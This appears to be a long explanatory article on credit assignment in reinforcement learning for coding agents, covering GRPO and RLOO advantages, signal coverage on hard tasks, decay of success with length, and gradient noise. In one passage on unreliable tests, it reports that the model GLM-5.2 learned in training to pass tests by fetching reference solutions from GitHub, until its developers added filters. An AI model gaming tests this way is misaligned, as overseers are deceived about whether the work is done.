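# Credit assignment in outcome-based reinforcement learning for long software projects

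## What is the credit assignment problem, and how are coding agents trained by reinforcement learning?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action in a sequence contributed to the final result. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to earn more. The problem is hardest when the program receives only one reward, late in the sequence. For example, if a chess program loses after forty moves, the loss doesn't show which move was bad.

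Coding agents are in the same position. A coding agent is a language model with tools to search a code base, edit files and run commands. It may issue dozens of commands before it submits its work, and in the most common form of training the only reward depends on whether the finished code passes a set of tests.

The name goes back to Marvin Minsky's 1961 paper *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, which asked how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Minsky's examples were chess, checkers and writing a computer program. Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the problem of deciding which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. In 2023, Pignatelli and colleagues reviewed the work that followed in a 56-page survey, which predates the use of these methods on language models, as Zhang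 (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*. The literature has grown quickly since. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose a new method.

### One bug, from the report to the verdict

Most training tasks for coding agents copy the format of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") in popular Python projects (Jimenez et al., 2023). The agent receives the text of an issue and a working copy of the whole project, and its final change counts as correct if it passes a hidden test suite (*HE-SNR*, 2026). The invented example below follows this format.

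A user of a date library reports that `parse_duration("-1:30")` returns minus 30 minutes instead of minus 90, because the code applies the minus sign to the hour and then adds the thirty minutes. The agent starts in a sandbox that holds the library as it was on the day of the report. It first searches for the function's name, and the sandbox returns the matching lines. A *step*, which many papers call a turn, is one output of the agent together with the sandbox's response. In the next few steps, the agent opens the file, writes a three-line script that reproduces the error, changes the line that handles the sign, and runs the library's existing tests. One of them now fails. The agent revises its change, runs the tests again, and submits its work at step 20. An *attempt*, also called a rollout or a trajectory, is the run from the first step to the submission, or to the point where a limit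 cuts it off. T is the number of steps in an attempt.

The model under training is the *policy*, a rule that gives every possible next action a probability based on what has happened so far. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) writes it as π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>), where θ is the model's weights, a<sub>t</sub> is the action at step t, and h<sub>t</sub> is the history, which consists of the issue text plus every command and output up to that point. The agent sees only what its commands have printed, not the full state of the sandbox, so the setting is formally a partially observable Markov decision process. Training software draws actions at random from the policy's probabilities, so the same model can make twenty different attempts at fixing the same bug, and all the methods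 in this section depend on that variation.

Two groups of tests then check the submission. *Fail-to-Pass* tests fail on the original code and pass after the library developers' fix; in the example, one of them checks that "-1:30" gives minus 90 minutes. *Pass-to-Pass* tests pass both before and after the developers' fix, and are used to detect whether the agent's change breaks something that used to work. The *outcome reward* is 1 if every test in both groups passes and 0 otherwise. A change that fixes "-1:30" but breaks "1:30" therefore gets 0, the same reward as a nonsense submission.

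Training often uses this pass-or-fail result directly as the reward. *SWE-Universe* (2026), a project that builds such tasks in bulk, does this with the result of each task's evaluation script. Golubev and colleagues add a penalty that starts at a set number of steps and grows linearly to minus 1 at the maximum. A correct fix that uses the entire step budget therefore scores 0, the same as a quick failure.

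Tests are easy to run and mostly reliable, but they sometimes give wrong results. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) set aside 400 tasks for evaluation from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, and had to drop two because an empty change passes their tests. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, four of 642 reference fixes failed in its test set-up. Some tests also give different results on identical code, for instance because they call an outside service. Golubev and colleagues ran tests 50 times and threw out the tasks whose results varied. Agents can also learn to pass tests without solving the task. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 learned in training to pass tests by means such as fetching the reference solution from GitHub. Its developers had to add a filter and a second language model to catch and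 block this. The credit assignment problem arises even when test results are correct, so the rest of this section assumes that they are.

### The training loop

Training repeats one cycle. The software picks some tasks, has the current policy attempt each one several times, and runs the hidden tests. It then converts the rewards into a number for each attempt and changes the weights so that actions from attempts with a positive number become more probable and actions from attempts with a negative number become less probable. Each such change to the weights is called an *update*. The changed policy then makes the next attempts.

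*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes a typical small-scale run, which trained a model with 9 billion parameters for 80 updates. Each update used 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, and every attempt could use up to 80 tool calls. The model therefore had to learn from 10,240 pass-or-fail verdicts, one per attempt, which covered as many as 819,200 tool calls. Golubev and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with ten attempts per cycle at each of 300 tasks in their first stage and at each of 100 tasks in their second.

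The rule that turns rewards into weight changes is the *policy gradient*. In words: for each action in an attempt, find the change to the weights that would make this action more probable, multiply it by how much better the attempt did than expected, and add up the results over all actions and all attempts. In symbols:

$$\nabla_\theta J \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\bigl(R-b\bigr)\right]$$

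J is the average reward that training is meant to raise, R is the outcome reward of the attempt, and b is the *baseline*, the expected reward. The difference R − b is the *advantage*. Without the baseline, the method is REINFORCE, the oldest of the family, which weights every action by the full reward.

With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, a failed attempt contributes nothing to the update, and a success on a task that the model always solves counts as much as a success on one that it almost never solves. Subtracting a baseline b fixes both problems, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as b does not depend on the action in question. This is because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own choices, and multiplying it by b still gives an average of zero. A good baseline also reduces how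 much individual updates vary around the average.

That leaves the question of where b comes from. The traditional answer is a *critic*, a second model that looks at an unfinished attempt and predicts its final reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm before the current wave, works this way. A critic is expensive, though, and hard to train on histories many thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). In 2024 Shao and colleagues proposed to do without it in *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO): make n attempts at the same task and compare each one with the group. If R̄ is the group's average reward and σ the standard deviation of its rewards, the advantage of attempt i is

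$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}$$

(Implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) A close relative, *REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO), compares each attempt with the average of the others and does not divide:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

If two of eight attempts at the duration bug succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. GRPO gives each success an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other seven attempts from each attempt's reward. A success therefore gets 1 − 1/7, about +0.86, because one of the other seven succeeded, and a failure gets 0 − 2/7, about −0.29, because two did. The eight advantages add up to zero under both methods. The table adds two other outcomes for comparison.

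| Successes in 8 attempts | GRPO: each success | GRPO: each failure | RLOO: each success | RLOO: each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |

Both methods reward a rare success more than a common one, and GRPO does so more steeply because it divides by σ. Zhang writes the GRPO advantage without this division, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the example, and *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that also omits it. Without the division, the GRPO advantage is the RLOO advantage multiplied by a constant (7/8 for a group of eight), so the choice between them matters little.

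Golubev and colleagues refine this basic method with DAPO, a descendant of GRPO that limits how far a single update can move the probability of any one token and discards attempts whose advantage is zero. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2's developers went back from group comparison to PPO and a critic, because the model's attempts had grown so long that the developers cut them into pieces, which were no longer suited to group averages.

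### Two separate difficulties

An action is a string of tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens. The advantage multiplies every term in that sum, so in a group-relative method, every token the model wrote during an attempt gets the same advantage. In a successful attempt at the duration bug, the tokens in the script that reproduced the error, the corrected line, and an unnecessary directory listing at step 2 all get an advantage of +1.73.

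Suppose first that all eight attempts fail. Every reward and the average are 0, so all eight advantages are 0 and the task contributes nothing to the update. This is true even if one attempt found the faulty line and got the fix wrong by one character, while another never opened the right file. The same happens when all eight succeed, though there is then less left to learn. A group contributes only if it contains both a success and a failure. The probability of this is the *signal coverage*, which can be very low for hard tasks.

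Now suppose two attempts succeed. There is a signal, but it applies to each attempt as a whole and doesn't show which steps mattered. In one of the six failures, the agent may have diagnosed the bug perfectly by step 5 and spoiled the fix at step 19, and training will make both the diagnosis and the mistake less likely. Zhang describes the reverse case, in which the agent makes a single wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. Golubev and colleagues trained successfully with this kind of reward, but they still list it among the open problems of their approach because spreading one number over thousands of tokens makes updates noisy and inefficient.

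This crude rule works through repetition. If writing a script to reproduce the error helps, attempts that include one will succeed more often than attempts that don't, and over many groups the upward adjustments to its probability will outnumber the downward ones. An unnecessary directory listing appears about equally often in successes and failures, so its adjustments roughly cancel. The formula is right on average, but the number of attempts needed for that average to become clear grows with the length of each attempt.

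These two difficulties both come from having a single reward at the end, but they need different remedies. Even a perfect method for dividing credit among steps would not help with a group of eight failures if it had only the differences between their rewards to divide, because all eight rewards are the same. Easier tasks, or more attempts per task, will produce groups with both successes and failures, but won't identify which steps in those attempts were good.

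### How long the attempts are

In 2024, coding agents took few turns per task. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced one of the first widely used tool sets for coding agents, reported that GPT-4 took an average of 14.71 turns on the SWE-bench tasks it solved, and that three quarters of those attempts ended within 18 turns. An agent that had not found a good approach in its first 10 to 20 turns rarely recovered.

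Attempts have since become several times longer. Zhang cites one SWE-bench set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens per turn. That figure is second-hand, but others are consistent with it. *SWE-Universe* allows up to 200 turns in training. The reinforcement-trained agent in *SWE-Master* (2026) most often took between 120 and 140 turns in evaluation, many more than the same model took before reinforcement learning, because it ran tests and revised its code more often. Its longer attempts also failed more often, which *SWE-Master* attributes to harder tasks needing more turns. According to Zhang, credit assignment methods have mostly been tested on much shorter attempts, of 5 to 30 turns.

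Developers' announcements from 2026 describe much longer runs. The Chinese company Moonshot AI presents two in its release post for Kimi K2.6. In one, the model rewrote the software that runs a small language model on a Mac, raising the small model's speed from about 15 to about 193 tokens per second with more than 4,000 tool calls over 12 hours. In the other, it reworked a financial matching engine with more than 1,000 tool calls over 13 hours. The later announcement of Kimi K3 adds a 48-hour chip-design run but doesn't give the number of tool calls. Zhipu AI similarly claims "hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls" for GLM-5.1 on its *GLM-5* project page. The Decoder pointed out at the time that all of Zhipu's demonstrations were internal and that no independent evaluation existed.

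If the counts are right, the longest of these runs had about sixty times as many steps as the SWE-bench average that Zhang cites. But the runs are demonstrations of finished models, chosen by the companies that sell those models, and neither Kimi announcement gives the length of the attempts used in training. A model can make 4,000 tool calls in a run without ever having been rewarded in training for an attempt that long. The tasks are also unusually well suited to long runs, because the agent can measure its own progress after every change, in tokens per second, trades per second or, in one of Zhipu's demonstrations, database queries per second. The agent with the duration bug, by contrast, submits at step 20 without having seen the tests that decide its reward.

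## Why does a pass-or-fail reward teach so little when most attempts fail?

A group in which every attempt fails contributes nothing to a group-relative update, so how much a model can learn from a hard task depends first on how often a group contains at least one success. The success rate p and the group size n determine that frequency.

### How often a group carries a signal

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then all n attempts succeed with probability p<sup>n</sup>, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. In every other case the group is mixed, so the signal coverage is

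$$P_{\text{sig}}(p,n) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculate coverage, the chance that a group of attempts contains both a success and a failure, for a task that the current policy solves once in twenty attempts (p = 0.05). Eight attempts all fail with probability 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 66%, and practically never all succeed, so coverage is 34%. Increasing the group to 32 attempts raises coverage to 81% without changing the task or the reward. The table gives coverage for other success rates.

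| Success rate p | Coverage, n = 8 | Coverage, n = 16 | Coverage, n = 32 | Attempts needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 97% | over 99% | 11 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 81% | 45 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 28% | 230 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3% | about 2,300 |

When successes are rare, the last column is roughly 2.3/p, so a tenfold lower success rate needs a tenfold larger group. Pu and colleagues choose the group size n by estimating p for the hardest tasks in a pilot run, then solving for the n that gives the desired coverage. They treat the result as a minimum because a small pilot gives only a rough estimate of p. The 2,300 attempts in the bottom row would take about 300 million tokens for one task in one update, at the 131,000 tokens per attempt that Zhang cites for SWE-bench.

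The formula is symmetric, so a task with p = 0.95 has the same coverage as one with p = 0.05.

A set of hard tasks usually has lower coverage than its average success rate suggests. If the policy solves one task in ten half the time and never solves the other nine, its average success rate is 5%, but only about 10% of groups of 32 will be mixed. If it solved every task 5% of the time, 81% would be. Real agents seem to behave a bit like the first case. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, relays a finding by Nguyen and Fithian about repeated runs on tasks from METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI agents. In 83% of cases, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So a group size chosen from an average will often be too small, and increasing it won't help with tasks that the policy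 never solves.

### One success against many failures

The mixed groups that a hard task does produce mostly contain a single success. At p = 0.05 and n = 8, this is true of 83% of them, and at p = 0.001 and n = 32, of 98%. Pu and colleagues derive what GRPO does with such a group. If k of n attempts succeed, the average reward is k/n and the standard deviation is √(k(n − k))/n. Dividing the distance from the average by the standard deviation gives

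$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}}$$

When only one of n attempts succeeds (k = 1), the success is weighted by √(n − 1) and each failure by −1/√(n − 1). In a group of 32, these weights are +5.57 and −0.18, so the success counts 31 times as much as any one failure. The failures' weights add up to the same size as the success's, but their effects on the model's parameters partly cancel. If the gradients of the 32 attempts were equally long and unrelated, the success would account for 31/32, or 97%, of the squared length of the group's combined gradient.

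RLOO and Dr. GRPO omit the division by σ, which leaves the ratio of 31 unchanged but shrinks the whole group's contribution. By the same measure, a group with one success in 32 then contributes about a third as much as a group with 16 successes, whereas under GRPO the two contribute equally.

An update from a hard task thus mostly trains the policy to imitate one attempt. This is what the developers want if the attempt succeeded because the agent understood the bug. But the agent may have succeeded by luck, or its submission may be wrong and have passed the tests anyway. If one wrong submission in a thousand passes, this hardly matters on a task that the policy solves half the time. On a task that it truly solves once in a thousand attempts, about half of all passes are false, and each false pass gets the full +5.57.

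Pu and colleagues suspect that earlier projects found their hardest tasks harmful to training, and dropped them, because those tasks give no learning signal for long stretches and then a sudden spike. Their own training, which used groups of 32 attempts per task, did better with the hardest tasks than without them.

### Why long tasks have low success rates

A simple model connects all this to the length of a task. Suppose that the agent makes a fatal mistake with probability e at each step, and that the attempt succeeds only if all T steps go right. Then

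$$p = (1-e)^T$$

An agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step succeeds in 90% of attempts at 100 steps and in 5% at 3,000. Every additional 693 steps halve the success rate and, once successes are rare, double the number of attempts needed for a given coverage. The next table combines the two formulas, assuming 2,000 tokens per step, which is roughly the average in the SWE-bench set-up that Zhang cites.

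| Steps T | Success rate at e = 0.1% | Attempts for 90% coverage | Tokens for that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 50% | 5 | 7 million |
| 1,400 | 25% | 9 | 25 million |
| 3,000 | 5% | 45 | 270 million |
| 6,900 | 0.1% | 2,300 | 32 billion |

The attempts in the last row are about ten times as long as those in the first, but the group takes over four thousand times as much compute.

Halving the error rate to 0.05% raises success at 3,000 steps from 5% to 22%, and the coverage of a group of eight from 34% to 87%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the more general point that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. Under the same assumptions, an agent's success rate falls to s after ln s / ln(1 − e) steps, where e is its error rate per step. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right falls below even odds at 69 steps,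 and one that gets 99.9% right does so at 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy makes the feasible task ten times longer.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant rate of failure per minute fitted METR's data about as well as the more complicated curve METR had used. The minutes are human working time, which METR uses to measure task length instead of steps. With a constant failure rate, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would imply, from about half on tasks of 1.5 hours to just above 20% at 12 hours.

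Ord has since abandoned the hypothesis. Zhao quotes him concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao doubts that too, for a reason Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder per minute than others, the combined curve looks as if the rate declines. Zhao proves that METR's type of curve, however precisely measured, can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help, and Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs points toward a rising rate for five leading models. But that result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in METR's newer data it also depends on how METR obtained the human times.

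### What happens when agents recover

The formula assumes that every step carries the same, independent risk, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. The second assumption is false for coding. In the duration bug example, the agent broke an existing test, noticed, and fixed its change before submitting. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined by hand successful attempts at 36 command-line tasks. The agent made an error and then repaired it in 39% to 44% of those attempts, depending on how it had been trained.

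An agent that repairs its mistakes can succeed much more often. If it catches half of them before they do lasting damage, the effective error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, which gives the 22% success at 3,000 steps calculated above. If it catches nine in ten, success at 3,000 steps is 74%. Success still falls exponentially with length, but more slowly, so the e in the formula should be the rate of *unrepaired* errors.

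How often agents repair their mistakes varies. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied pairs of errors within an attempt and found that agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors. They recovered from 76.0% when the earlier error was of the same type and 47.5% when it wasn't. Agents that repaired only some of their errors completed about as many tasks as agents that repaired none. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) discusses a collection of 2,518 attempts in which agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. It models an attempt as moving between three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and irreversibly failed. With its illustrative values, a clean attempt has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated attempt has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never recovers, attempts that haven't yet failed do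 so at a long-run rate of 3% per step. A 50% chance of recovery per step cuts that rate more than tenfold.

The assumption of independence can fail in either direction. In an experiment described in the same study, inserting wrong outputs into a model's history lowered its later accuracy. But *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that assuming a constant error rate per token overstates the problem for language models, because they can look back over what they have written, and their error rate sometimes drops partway through a text.

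Measured curves are correspondingly mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) collected 10,664 attempts and compared three shapes of decline for 36 combinations of model and task. The constant-rate formula fitted best in 28. In the others, success stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then collapsed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), with 23,392 attempts by ten models, reports a decline faster than the formula for most models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded in 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% for tasks four times as long, and it managed 22.2%. But the average over the ten models doesn't fit that description well. It fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, where the same rule applied to the average gives 34%, and it didn't fall any further on the longest tasks. (An average over unequal models does decline more slowly than its members, so this comparison is rough.)

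For training, the exact shape matters less than the agent's current success rate on the training tasks. The formula shows how quickly that rate can approach zero as tasks get longer. It doesn't reliably predict whether a particular agent can learn from a particular 3,000-step task, because a modest difference in recovery moves the success rate from 5% to 74%.

### Counting the bits

A different argument for the same pessimism counts information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If attempts succeed with probability p, the verdict on one attempt carries on average

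$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, the maximum, 0.29 bits at p = 0.05, and 0.011 bits at p = 0.001, where the verdict is almost always the expected failure.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord compares these numbers with pretraining, the first phase of training, when a model learns to predict the next token of human text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most text is fairly predictable to a model that has read a lot, so Ord estimates that the model gets about 3 bits of information per token for most of pretraining. As a check, he divides GPT-4's approximate storage capacity by the number of tokens in its training data and again gets about 3 bits per token.

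With a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit of information from each long attempt. DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem in its first version and about 23,000 in a later one, so training on such problems yields less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agent tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, Ord guesses that each attempt uses a million output tokens, and concludes that training yields around a millionth as much information as pretraining does for the same computation. He also quotes the software engineer Steve Newman, who says that learning one bit per month from month-long projects is a slow way to make progress.

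Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, looked at the success rate instead of the length, using an imagined task whose answer is one token. Asked to complete "The sky is", a model in pretraining sees that the answer was "blue". If it gave that word probability p, it learns −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, which is more when the word was less expected. In reinforcement learning, it guesses a word and learns only whether the guess was right. For a random guess among 100,000 words, pretraining gives 16.6 bits and the verdict gives about 0.0002 on average. The verdict is more informative when p is above 0.5, but Patel argues that an ordinary scale exaggerates this half of the range. Scaling laws, the observed relations between computation and performance, suggest that raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computation as raising it from there to 1 in 1,000.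 Most of the computation is therefore spent at success rates where verdicts give almost no information. He adds that the rare successes produce a "giant spike" in the gradient, which is the lone-success effect again.

In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, described a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and gets three right. Training then reinforces every token of those three, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", and contrasted it with how people go back over a solution and work out which parts they did well. He still considered earlier methods, mainly imitation of people, much worse.

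### Why reinforcement learning works anyway

Bits per token do not measure the value of training, because reinforcement learning gets very few of them and still works. The main run of Pu and colleagues consisted of 259,200 attempts, whose pass-or-fail results would fit into 32 kilobytes. The run more than doubled their agent's success rate on unseen tasks, which nobody would expect from pretraining on 32 kilobytes of text.

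A pass-or-fail reward can still be useful mainly because a pretrained model starts close to good behavior. A coding model can already write Python, has been trained on many bug reports, and can usually produce a sensible attempt. Reinforcement learning only needs to shift probability among things the model already does. If an agent writes a script to reproduce the error in one attempt out of ten, making it do so every time takes log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits. Teaching Python to a random network through pass-or-fail rewards would take vastly more. Systems that learned video games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play because they had to learn everything from the reward, so they are a poor guide to what a reward can do for a pretrained model.

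The bits from pretraining and reinforcement learning also carry information about different things. Pretraining teaches a model to predict everything in its data, and most of that has no bearing on whether a patch will pass its tests, so nearly all of those bits are noise for fixing bugs. The pass-or-fail verdict measures exactly what the developers want to improve. Its noise averages out over many attempts, whereas more next-token data keeps training the model toward prediction in general. Both critics accept part of this. Ord notes that his figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and that the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth little. Patel calls the bits from reinforcement learning fewer but very valuable, partly because human text seldom includes the thinking people use to correct a mistake.

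Counting bits per token can also mislead because a single bit of reward can change the probability of every action in a successful attempt. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the policy gradient is identical to the gradient of next-token training on the agent's own successful attempts. The update may use thousands of tokens, but the reward provides only one bit of information, because the model wrote those tokens itself and learns only from the selection of an entire worked solution.

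Ord reconciles his estimate with reinforcement learning's successes by suggesting that it produces depth in the areas developers train on, without the breadth that came from pretraining. He cites DeepMind's early game-playing agents, where training on one Atari game usually made another harder to learn. If he is right, scarce information will leave models without skills outside the training tasks, and benchmarks close to those tasks won't detect the gap.

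He has also argued that reinforcement learning scales badly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers takes 10,000 times more computation in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind this estimate are thin, that methods have probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3, the models he used, and that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that no amount of extra computation when answering would. Scarce information can't fully explain bad scaling. If each bit takes a million times more computation throughout training, every gain takes more computation, but the gain from each tenfold increase doesn't shrink. It shrinks only if the handicap grows during training.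 One way this can happen is that attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number already made, 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many attempts.

Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* describes a more optimistic case in which current or emerging algorithms can derive a learning signal for individual tokens from a single outcome after millions of tokens.

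### What is left of the argument

None of these replies helps with a group in which every attempt fails, because they all require a model that already succeeds sometimes. Developers therefore often train the model on examples of agent work before reinforcement learning, a phase called "mid-training", to raise its initial success rate. Patel also recommends making the tasks harder only as the model improves. When no attempt at a task succeeds, the training signal has to come from somewhere else, such as the contents of the failed attempts.

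The millionfold ratio, by contrast, is not a sound measure of how efficiently a model learns, because it counts a bit about the wording of a web page the same as a bit about whether the code works. The ceiling is valid, and it falls as attempts get longer. With a 0.1% chance of error and 2,000 tokens per step, a 700-step attempt yields at most about 0.7 bits per million tokens, and a 6,900-step attempt about 0.0008, a drop by a factor of roughly 860. The extra tokens alone account for a factor of ten. The remaining factor of about 87 comes from the lower success rate, and developers can regain it with a more reliable agent, better recovery from errors, or a better choice of tasks. The factor of ten remains as long as each attempt ends in one pass-or-fail verdict. Scores for partial success would raise the ceiling, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from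 them.

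## Why is it harder to tell which step mattered in a longer attempt?

Even in a group with both successes and failures, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the useful actions become harder to identify as irrelevant ones accumulate. In the simplest model, the number of attempts needed to identify them grows in proportion to the attempt length, T. Real training can need fewer or more attempts, depending on how the steps share the model's weights and whether a critic predicts the outcome along the way.

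### How noise adds up over an attempt

For one attempt, the policy gradient is a sum of T terms, one per step. Each term is the gradient ∇ log π for the chosen action, called the step's *score*, multiplied by the advantage R − b. Irrelevant actions also contribute terms, which cancel only over many attempts, and a longer attempt contains more of these terms.

In a simple example, an agent makes T choices between left and right, tossing a fair coin for each, and each choice has its own parameter. Only one choice affects the outcome. The attempt succeeds 75% of the time if the agent goes right there and 25% of the time if it goes left. The reward R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the baseline b is the average reward, 0.5, so R − b is always +½ or −½. Under the usual logistic parametrization, the score of each choice is also +½ for right and −½ for left. An attempt's gradient estimate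 for every parameter is the product of these two numbers, so it is always +¼ or −¼.

For an irrelevant choice, the two values are equally common and average to zero. For the pivotal choice, +¼ turns up in 75% of attempts, so the average is 1/8. The true gradient then has a squared length, or *energy*, of (1/8)² = 1/64, while the estimate from one attempt has an energy of T × (1/4)² = T/16. The difference is noise, and averaging over N attempts divides it by N:

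$$\text{signal energy}=\frac{1}{64},\qquad \text{noise energy}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{T}{16}-\frac{1}{64}\right)=\frac{4T-1}{64N}$$

The two are equal at N = 4T − 1 attempts, where the update typically points about 45 degrees away from the true gradient. The table again assumes 2,000 tokens per step.

| Steps T | Attempts until noise equals signal | Total steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 199 | about 10,000 | 20 million |
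| 500 | 1,999 | about 1 million | 2 billion |
| 5,000 | 19,999 | about 100 million | 200 billion |

Training on longer attempts takes more computation because it needs more attempts and each one has more steps. When attempts are 100 times as long, training takes 10,000 times the computation.

The example makes the problem easier by assuming that half of all attempts succeed. If the average success rate is p, and the pivotal choice moves it between 0.5p and 1.5p, the same calculation gives N = 4T(1 − p)/p − 1. At p = 0.05, attempts of 5,000 steps require a sample of 380,000 instead of 20,000. The difficulties described in this section and the previous one therefore multiply.

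Zhang gives the same scaling for language models, with a gradient variance proportional to T times the variance of the reward, and concludes that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse at 100 turns than at one. In the toy case, that factor applies to the update as a whole. The noise on the pivotal parameter doesn't depend on T, and three attempts are enough to bring it down to the size of the signal, whether the agent makes 50 choices or 5,000. A separate tally for each choice could identify the pivotal one fairly quickly, because the largest of T random tallies grows only with the square root of ln T. About 8 ln T attempts bring that largest tally down to the size of the real effect. That is 31 attempts for 50 choices and 68 for 5,000, though a reliable answer would take a few times more.

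So with separate parameters, the important step is still easy to find in a long attempt. The harm comes from the meaningless changes to all the other parameters. Training software usually caps the length of an update, and these changes take up most of that length. With eight attempts, the pivotal parameter gets about 20% of the update's length at T = 50 and 2% at T = 5,000.

### What changes when all steps share the same weights

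A language model uses the same weights to produce the action at every step, which can make the noise either more or less harmful.

Suppose first that a single parameter sets the chance of going right at all T choices, and that still only one choice matters. The ratio of noise to signal remains (4T − 1)/N, but all the noise now affects the parameter that controls the choice that matters. For a 5,000-step task, reducing that parameter's noise to the level of its signal now takes 19,999 attempts, up from three when each choice had its own parameter.

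Now suppose that success depends on a habit. The attempt succeeds 75% of the time if the agent gets most of its T choices right, and 25% of the time otherwise. A coding agent's habit of running the tests after each edit might work like this. The terms from different steps now tend to push the shared parameter in the same direction. Their average sum is about (1/8)√(2T/π), so the signal energy grows with T as fast as the noise does. The two are equal after 2π − 1 attempts (just over five), regardless of T.

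Real tasks contain both kinds of decision. If the toy cases are a guide, a final reward can teach a general way of working from long attempts with little extra difficulty, but it is a poor way to teach a decision that comes up once in thousands of steps, such as the choice of a database design.

Each step's score averages to zero given everything that happened before it, so the scores of different steps are uncorrelated even when the steps share weights. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) describes their sum as a random walk, with a variance that increases with every step. For rewards between 0 and 1, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) uses this to show that the noise relative to the signal grows at most in proportion to T, provided that the average squared length of each step's score stays below a constant and the true gradient doesn't shrink as attempts get longer. In the control tasks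 that the paper measured, the squared length of the true gradient increased with T, as in the habit example, so the batch size needed should grow more slowly than T. If success becomes rarer with length, the gradient can shrink, and the noise relative to the signal can then grow faster than T.

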